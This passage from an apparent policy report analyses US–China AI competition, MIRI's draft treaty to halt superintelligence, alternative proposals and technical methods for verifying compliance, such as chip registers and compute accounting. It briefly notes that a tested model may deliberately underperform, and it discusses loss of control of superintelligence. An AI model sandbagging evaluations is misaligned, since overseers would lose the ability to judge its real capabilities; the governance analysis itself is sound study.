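Some critics reject the idea that the two countries are in a single race. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare the situation to a stag hunt in which the prize is partly avoiding mistakes, such as one government escalating because it overestimates the threat from the other. A speaker on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that American companies are betting on AI that can do almost anything a person can do on a computer, while China is running "a different kind of race", or several.

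The language can also lead governments to compete harder, as the American response to Soviet boasts about missiles in the late 1950s shows. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of promoting an AI cold war while denying that he wants one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has held back an international framework for safe AI.

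However, rhetoric is only part of the explanation. American export controls would restrict Chinese developers regardless of how people described the competition, and the podcast speaker acknowledges that China is trying to keep up with American models. The two countries could also compete for the same chips, customers and military advantages even if their aims differ.

If China does care more about spreading AI through its economy than about reaching superintelligence first, an agreement should be easier to negotiate. China would give up less by accepting a limit on automated research, and being behind at the frontier would matter less to it. The United States could test this by proposing a limit on automated research that left ordinary uses of AI alone. A refusal would not prove that China was racing, because China might object to inspections or doubt that American companies would comply.

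## A draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

Neither 2026 summit produced a treaty text, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had already written one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. A shorter conference version followed in July 2026. The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

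Scher and colleagues think that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that losing control of it would probably mean human extinction. They argue that even a chance of extinction of around 10%, the figure many experts give, would justify a halt. They also think a halt has to be global. By their estimate, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pact between the two countries alone might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

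### What the fifteen articles would do

| Articles | Subject | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | Purpose and definitions | No member develops superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory do so |
| III, XIII, XIV | Treaty body, model tests, amendments | The United States and China jointly control the agreement |
| IV | Training | No training runs above a fixed number of FLOP |
| V–VII | Chips | Members move large clusters to declared sites and accept monitoring |
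| VIII–IX | Research | No work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train |
| X | Intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections | Members share evidence and protect informants |
| XI–XII | Disputes and enforcement | Responses range from a request for clarification to a military strike |
| XV | Withdrawal | A departing state gives a year's notice and gives up its AI chips |

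The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### The training limits in chips and days

Members would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be free of oversight. A stricter cap of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because many are available for anyone to download and no government could recall them. People could keep using existing models.

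The main cap is far below current practice. It is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about a ninetieth of the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run calculated earlier. Even training DeepSeek's V3, which used about three times the cap, would have been illegal.

Members would have to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

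| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The assumed speed is optimistic. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip used in the earlier example, 16 chips would need five years to reach the cap. A hidden cluster of that size is therefore of little use for cheating, but a data center with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap in about seven hours. Large sites need continuous monitoring, and the draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough.

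Article V gives members 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site. An appendix to the same document has a less optimistic timeline, in which governments locate clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 within 100 days, but may take two years to find the smallest. Most chips are in large clusters, so governments would still locate most of the world's AI computing power quickly.

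The treaty body would also monitor chip factories and could stop production at any factory it was unable to track. The United States and China could jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile them before leaving the agreement.

### Better algorithms and the research ban

A FLOP limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ today, which is close to the frontier example. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 undeclared chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. A single invention can also cause a large drop at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the computing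 required by a factor of about seven.

The draft treaty would therefore restrict research too. Members would ban research into major improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered chips, and better AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing this research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would stay legal.

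The draft covers methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required", but this boundary is hard to draw because researchers often can't know how much a method will save until they try it. A better way to train a model of proteins may turn out to work for language models too. Scher and colleagues leave such cases to a division of the treaty body, which would answer researchers' questions and revise the boundary over time. American officials already do something similar with nuclear secrets, under a 1946 law that treats certain information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

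Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the ban is necessary because AI would keep advancing through better algorithms if governments limited only computing. Their plan does need a ban for this reason, but that doesn't make the ban easier to apply. Scientists who misjudged the boundary between banned and permitted research could face punishment, so many would probably avoid permitted work close to it.

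Enforcement is harder still. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) called checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, so governments might be able to track many of them. They would be much less likely to find a few people testing a new approach on ordinary computers.

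One important assumption in the draft is also out of date. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, so a treaty could let people run them freely. They warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. Claude already leads about a quarter of the work on Anthropic's next models, so a treaty signed now would probably need controls on use, which are more intrusive and which the draft mostly leaves for later.

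### Two governments with a veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, would have created an agency open to every member. The agency's 15-seat council would have included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority could have ordered a challenge inspection like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

The November 2025 draft gives control to a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Both have to agree on every council decision, and either can veto a decision by the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body can tighten the training limits alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

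The smaller council is more realistic, since neither China nor the United States is likely to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into its data centers. But challenge inspections now need both members' consent, even when one of them is under suspicion. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had violated the treaty. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggested would suit this treaty better.

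Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having both governments run their own verification programs. Each government would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other surveillance, or to hide anything from them.

### What a state would have to disclose

| What a member declares | When | Who sees it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, type, number and serial numbers of chips in large clusters | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days | Technical body, United States, China | Confidentiality rules |
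| Planned movements of AI chips | 14 days ahead | The same | Confidentiality rules |
| Code, data and expected FLOP for runs above 10²² | Before training starts | The same, with American and Chinese inspectors on site | Supervised access; inspectors take no data away |
| How declared clusters are using their chips | Continuously | The same | Less foreign access to sensitive sites |
| Controlled research | As it happens | Research division, with a representative from each member | Reports omit private details where possible |

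The public would learn very little. The technical body would test new models but publish details only if its head thought doing so might reduce the risk of extinction.

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency would keep declarations about training confidential unless it found a violation. The later draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. This gives each government much better grounds for confidence, because neither has to trust an international official's summary. Chinese officials would also see what American companies declared, and vice versa.

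A stolen training method would be less valuable while nobody could legally use it in a large run, but it would regain its value if the agreement collapsed. The chip register lists the location of every large cluster, so a government planning an attack could use it as a list of targets. Iran sees a similar risk in nuclear inspections.

Employees are another source of information. Members would have to protect people who reported violations and offer them asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not be used against them.

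### A path that begins with transparency

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch a path with six stages, which they describe as hypothetical:

1. The two governments promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each begins tracking its chips and makes limited declarations.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials. Each year they confidentially disclose what their most important AI systems can do, what hardware those systems use, and where their data centers are. They also announce large training runs in advance.
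3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect, and more countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on safety, while governments prepare for the effects on jobs and the distribution of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, with safeguards in place.

The incident channel and dialogue that the US government announced in September 2026 resemble part of the second stage. The race models suggest that this stage could make a race worse, because each government would learn about the other's capabilities and plans before either had accepted a limit. Governments could reduce this risk by exchanging chip counts first and capability reports only once limits were in force, although chip counts also show who is ahead.

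### Violators, outsiders and states that leave

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. The attacker would have to limit the harm to civilians, publicly explain its aim and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The council would review each attack afterward, but China and the United States could each veto any criticism of their own attacks.

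The same article applies to countries that never joined. MIRI proposes to attract them with supervised access to members' computing and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. MIRI concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel out its advantage in computing, but thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. The threat of force is also less credible against a nuclear-armed outsider, which would not have promised to accept an attack without retaliating.

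A member could leave after 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that left in order to race probably wouldn't hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that members could install switches in one another's clusters to let either side permanently shut down the other's chips.

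### Sabotage as a deterrent

Between the two council members, the treaty would therefore rest largely on the threat each posed to the other's data centers. Some strategists think this threat could restrain states even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would have little reason to try to dominate its rivals with AI, because it could expect them to disable the project before it succeeded.

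A simple calculation shows what the threat requires. Let q be the chance that a rival discovers and stops a secret project in time. Let G be what the cheat gains if the project succeeds, and L what it loses if the rival stops it. Sabotage deters the project when

qL ≥ (1 − q)G.

If the gain from success is three times the loss from failure, q has to be at least 75%. The threat therefore still requires monitoring, since nobody can sabotage a project they haven't found. A strike after training ends may also come too late, because the owner may already have copied the model. The frontier training run worked out earlier takes 26 days, and the treaty's process for explaining a suspicion could use up the first five.

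The other danger is an attack made by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm leading to an attack were 3% each year, the chance of at least one such attack during a 20-year halt would be about 46%. Nuclear deterrence depends on threats that each side hopes never to carry out, but a government relying on sabotage might have to act early and on uncertain evidence. Its target might retaliate against something other than a data center. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to bury its chips, scatter them or put them beside something no enemy would want to hit.

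Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear program, including the strikes of June 2025, as a precedent. Iran has continued to exclude inspectors, which suggests that an attack on a data center could deprive the attacker of its best source of information about what remained. Remote shutdown switches would avoid explosions and casualties, but both governments would worry about hackers, or about a rival using the switches during an unrelated crisis.

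### The costs MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their agreement's drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets. The United States would give up its technological lead, a striking concession in an agreement that needs American support. China would have more reason to accept this halt than a freeze that preserved existing advantages, though the United States would still start with more chips and better models.

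They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who doubts that it is near would see little benefit in exchange for new surveillance powers and a ban on publishing some research.

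They say governments lack the political will to sign, but expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change governments' minds quickly.

Even willing leaders would face legal obstacles. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own America's laboratories and data centers, that courts protect their property, and that treaties need the Senate's consent. He was criticizing a different plan, but his points apply at least as strongly to MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips at monitored sites, and suggest that the government could use its constitutional power to take private property with compensation. That might solve the property problem, but two-thirds of the Senate would still have to agree to let Chinese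 inspectors approve American training runs.

### Waiting until danger is shown

A treaty could impose fewer restrictions at first and require a halt only when tests reveal a serious danger. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty of this kind in 2025. Developers above a computing threshold would accept audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Wagman's pact, with its agreed warning signs, has a similar structure.

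A government that considers the risk small can sign this kind of agreement, even if it would reject MIRI's halt, because it gives up little if the danger never appears. But the two sides would have to interpret the evidence the same way when they had the most to lose by stopping, and the developer closest to the trigger would have a strong reason to dispute the test.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control its use and every copy of it. Delay also lets more chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities. In his talk, Scher compared development to driving toward a cliff in fog. The analogy is persuasive if a single model could cause an irreversible disaster. If danger grows gradually and early failures are survivable, a conditional treaty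 could work, provided governments had already built the inspection system and could stop training within days.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario running to 2040 in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

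Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the design. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move almost all of them to data centers that both could audit. They would then cap AI capability and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems under tight security to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

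Even with this slowdown, change would be fast by ordinary standards. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and an America where only 8% of people have paid work by the mid-2030s.

| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| When restraint begins | When the treaty takes effect | When tests show serious danger | When the deal takes effect |
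| What happens to capability | Halts, possibly for decades | Rises until the trigger | Rises under a shared ceiling, then pauses |
| AI research | Banned if it advances general AI | Allowed until the trigger | Public |
| Main risk | The halt collapses or someone evades it | The trigger comes too late | The permitted systems are already dangerous |

The AI Futures Project gives three reasons against a complete halt. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and a long halt gives the treaty more time to do so. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so building a dangerous system may eventually require only a university's equipment. A long halt also gives secret projects more time to succeed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

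If a country had the equivalent of 5 million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would be equivalent to 75,000 H100s, enough to exceed MIRI's training cap in under four hours. A secret project of that size would give the country a greater advantage if everyone else had stopped than if permitted AI systems kept improving. MIRI's research ban is meant to slow such a project by denying it new ideas.

Plan A does the opposite and makes research public, so that no company can hide a breakthrough. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could find out which methods are frightening and stop using them. Publication would also reduce the reward for discovering something first. But it would give discoveries to secret projects and countries outside the deal, and nobody could withdraw a dangerous method after publishing it.

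China might prefer Plan A to a freeze that left it behind, because a shared ceiling would hold both countries to the same level. The two governments would still have to agree on when to raise it. A critical essay, *AI 2040*, objects that the plan explains in detail how each side would monitor the other's computing but provides no procedure for making decisions. MIRI's draft has one, but it requires American and Chinese agreement on everything, so the existing limits would stay in place if the two disagreed. Under Plan A, a disagreement about the ceiling could leave a government with thousands of undeclared chips convinced that the other was holding it back.

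## How compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both need inspectors who can find a country's AI chips and tell what those chips are doing. Two reports examine whether this is possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long dozens of verification methods would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how to combine methods so that one catches violations that another misses. Both reports assume that the government being inspected is willing to spend heavily to hide a violation.

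### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which house AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each new chip as it leaves the factory and track it for the rest of its life.

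Chips already in use are harder to trace, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Governments would have to declare where they are. Inspectors would then visit each site, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and install cameras to detect any removal of chips between visits. If 5% of the registered chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen chips from the register has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, however large the site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a register and inspections would take less than a year to prepare, but it would be difficult to persuade governments to admit the inspectors.

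Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location without entering the building by timing its reply to a signal. A server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip replies with a message signed by a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers narrows down the area. The method works only if the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable government. They suggest that a separate device, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the chip, might be ready sooner than a redesigned chip.

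### Ruling out a large training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must verify that nobody is using them to train a model above the agreed limit. Switching the chips off would guarantee this, but it would also prevent every other use of them. Scher and Thiergart describe several less drastic methods.

One way to check compliance is to restrict the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred can answer users' questions efficiently. Inspectors could therefore require a data center to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. They would check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The slow links would hinder large-scale training, but they would also hamper services that handle images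 or video, and better ways of training over slow connections could make the restriction useless.

Another method is for inspectors to repeat parts of a training run. The operator keeps a detailed record of each run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose stretches of the run at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results with the record. Checking a long run this way takes far less computing than the run itself.

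Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic from outside. These signals are weak evidence if a government is trying to mislead inspectors, but they are more useful if an inspector first reads the code for an approved task and records the pattern the task produces. The inspector then needs to see the code again only if the pattern changes.

### A month of compute accounting

Repeating declared work shows that it happened, but not that the data center did nothing else. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the declared work with everything the chips could have done. One of the formulas in Baker and colleagues is

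chip-hours explained = operations reported / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency).

Take a declared data center with 10,000 H100 chips over a 30-day month. It has 7.2 million chip-hours available. With 8-bit arithmetic, each chip can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run job achieves about half of that. Each chip-hour is therefore worth 3.6 × 10¹⁸ useful operations, and the whole month is worth about 2.6 × 10²⁵. The operator reports the following:

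| Use | Operations reported | Chip-hours explained |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 million |
| Approved small training runs | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 million |
| Idle time, confirmed by power meters | None | 0.5 million |
| Unexplained | – | 0.7 million |

The unexplained capacity, about 10% of the total, would allow 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times MIRI's cap on a training run. A run at the cap would need about 278,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the month's capacity. Inspectors would want to investigate even smaller gaps, perhaps 2%, because gaps at several sites could add up.

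The gap may have an innocent explanation. If the operator answered its customers at 45% efficiency instead of 50%, that work took nearly 5.6 million chip-hours, and the gap falls to 2%. Inspectors should therefore first ask the operator for an explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could then examine the site more closely, request more of the underlying records, and in an extreme case demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation.

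Accounting gets less useful as sites grow. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a run at MIRI's cap would use only 0.4% of the month's capacity, much less than the uncertainty about efficiency. The 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP frontier training run calculated earlier would use about 35% and be very hard to miss. The method therefore suits a limit near today's frontier much better than the one MIRI proposes.

### Six layers of checks

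Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declarations are true, whether the declared work obeys the rules, whether the declared sites were used for anything else, and whether there are any undeclared sites. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are least able to answer, so excellent monitoring of declared sites is little help if nobody can find hidden ones.

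They propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle help with all four questions.

| Layer | What it observes | Main gap | What can cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, data and models a chip runs | Flawed features, and older chips without them | Separate devices attached to the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic the taps cannot reach or decode | Power sensors and repeated work |
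| Power and other physical sensors | How hard the chips are working | Small discrepancies | Records kept inside the chips |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Projects run by a few loyal people | Technical monitoring and intelligence |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' accounts | People who lie well or know little | Whistleblowers and technical records |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and communications | Evidence that is uncertain or too secret to share | Inspections that follow up a tip |

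Features inside the chips could give the most precise evidence, because each chip would keep a signed record of its work. But hardware security has a poor history. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The inspecting country would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed.

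Taps and sensors are separate devices, so they avoid some of these problems. Both governments could examine the designs, take random samples apart, and fit the devices to existing chips. The most thorough taps would still require new hardware around the chips, and precise sensing might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

The technical layers work only on chips that inspectors know about. To deal with hidden chips, inspectors could track chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart also propose, or governments could require chips that stop working unless their license is regularly renewed. Whoever issues the licenses could then shut down another country's computing, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

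The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for the first Gemini models. Many of them could notice a large violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees should regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, for the same length of time, so that an employer could not tell who had reported something. Each employee would read what the employer had declared about that employee's work and say whether it was accurate. The two sides would agree in advance which questions inspectors could ask, to protect trade secrets. Rewards and offers of asylum could encourage people to speak.

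Interviews can also expose a violation that nobody meant to reveal, if colleagues give conflicting accounts. Intelligence gathering is the only method that can work without the other government's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries would have to rely on what the United States or China chose to tell them, although those two countries would each have a strong interest in exposing the other's violations.

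### Checking a model without seeing it

Scher and Thiergart's remaining task is to confirm that test results are authentic. A company could submit a harmless model for testing and use a more dangerous one. The inspector therefore needs proof that both are the same model, but the company doesn't want to reveal its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the inspector doesn't want to reveal the test questions. A sealed computing environment could protect both:

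1. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
2. The company supplies the model and the inspector supplies the questions, both encrypted.
3. The program runs the test and calculates a hash of the model, a short code that changes if any part of the model changes.
4. Only the hash and a result of "pass" or "fail" leave the environment, with a digital signature.
5. The inspector compares the hash with one from the chips that serve the company's customers.

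A pass-or-fail result is one bit of information. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model through the test result. More detailed results would help inspectors but reveal more. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes might give away an algorithm. Inspectors could use the same kind of environment to repeat parts of a training run without reading its code or data.

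Confidential Computing, a security feature that Nvidia and other chip designers already offer, is one way to build this environment. The alternative is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers in a building that both sides guard. The inspecting government supplies and secures the machines, while the inspected government controls the building and searches everything that leaves. The cluster takes more work to set up, but the inspector does not have to trust the other side's chips.

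The UK AI Security Institute has tried the first approach in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but it didn't test whether the approach could withstand a hostile government. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia's version worked on only one H100 at a time in late 2024, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Even if the hashes match, the test may underestimate the model, because the model may deliberately do badly or the testers may not know how to bring out its full abilities.

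### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart gave these estimates in November 2024:

| Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Chip register, site inspections, whistleblower programs, interviews | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Recognizing approved work from power use and similar signals | Under 2 years |
| Matching a tested model to the one in use | 1–4 years |
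| Repeating parts of declared work | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips remotely | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-proof devices that monitor a chip's work | 2–5 years |

Even the longest of these would end in 2029 if serious work had begun at once, but much of that work had not begun. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that little or no research was being done on most of the technical problems they listed. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices.

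*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that crosses a data center's link to the outside world. Inspectors could use these records as evidence in later checks without needing a processor that both sides trust, but the records would not reveal hidden sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, are not yet feasible.

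Export controls may provide the first large trial of some of these methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export controls to test techniques that a later treaty could adopt. It describes video tours of data centers, in which a remote auditor directs the camera, as relatively established, but it considers audits of how much computing cloud companies supply to each customer novel. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes location checks as a leading proposal for dealing with large-scale chip smuggling. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to help data center operators keep track of their chips.

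Chip location tracking built for American export enforcement could be a poor starting point for a treaty with China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American legislators proposed making tracking compulsory. Beijing would probably want equal access to the location data and a say in how the tracking worked.

So far, the calls for pacing have done more to give evaluators access than to develop the technology inspectors would need. There is little public sign that either government has begun testing these methods with the other. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capability work, which would have been a modest form of compute accounting, but Anthropic dropped the plan.

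*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) advises AI researchers to prepare the technical work even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. There is a good precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The results helped the two governments agree on how to verify a limit on underground tests. A first AI experiment could be much less sensitive, such as counting the chips in one commercial data center in each country.

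### What would stay hard to verify

The clearest limit of these checks is that they could miss small sites. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. Below that scale, inspectors would also have to consider consumer hardware. 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so MIRI's limit of 16 undeclared H100s would equal about 48 gaming cards. A cluster that small would need years to reach MIRI's training cap, but inspectors could not realistically expect to find every one.

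Small gaps in verification matter more as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years the 2% of a data center's computing that inspectors couldn't account for could do what 54% of it can do today. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't hold back a given capability forever. It could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before they spread, and limits on chip production could extend that time.

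Training is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Developers increasingly use existing models to generate training data, so part of building a new model now resembles answering customers' requests. Outside measurements are too coarse to separate the two reliably, so inspectors would need records from inside the chips or the ability to repeat the computation.

Automated AI research is even harder to check. Much of it consists of existing models writing code and running small experiments, which can be done on ordinary computing services and may never involve a large training run. Slow links between groups of chips would not stop it, because they are meant to leave ordinary use unaffected. Automation also weakens the checks that depend on people. If AI systems do the work of several hundred researchers, there are fewer employees to interview or who might report a violation.

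AI systems might replace some of the witnesses who are no longer available. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both governments trusted could read sensitive records and report only its conclusion. Baker and colleagues point out that the system's memory could then be erased, unlike a human inspector's. Scher and Thiergart also consider training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this may be feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but extremely difficult for much more capable ones. This safeguard would therefore be least reliable for the systems that a treaty on superintelligence is meant to prevent.

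### How certain detection has to be

Some of these gaps are tolerable because a good chance of being caught may deter a government. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspecting state might accept 90% confidence. In the earlier calculation about sabotage, a 75% chance of detection was enough to deter it when the gain from success was three times the loss from failure. If three layers of checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site and fail independently, at least one will expose it 87.5% of the time. The figure could be much closer to 50% if the same group of loyal officials could defeat all three.

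The more a state could gain by cheating, the more certain detection must be. If a state stood to gain 20 times as much from a successful violation as it would lose by being caught, the chance of detection would have to be at least 95% to deter it. Inspectors would also need to discover the violation in time to respond. The argument that detection need only be likely is therefore persuasive for very large training runs, which take weeks, occupy a lot of hardware and involve many people. It is much weaker for automated research, where one undetected success could give a state a lead that keeps growing.

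More sensitive checks also bring more false alarms. If inspectors checked 200 data centers every month and wrongly suspected 1% of them each time, they would have 24 false alarms a year. A government that treated each one as proof of cheating would soon abandon the treaty. Panda argues that good verification requires governments to avoid worst-case thinking, and that the main obstacles to checking compliance with nuclear agreements were political.

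Governments can also leave out of a treaty whatever they cannot agree to inspect. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the main difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests was the number of annual inspections on each other's territory. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.
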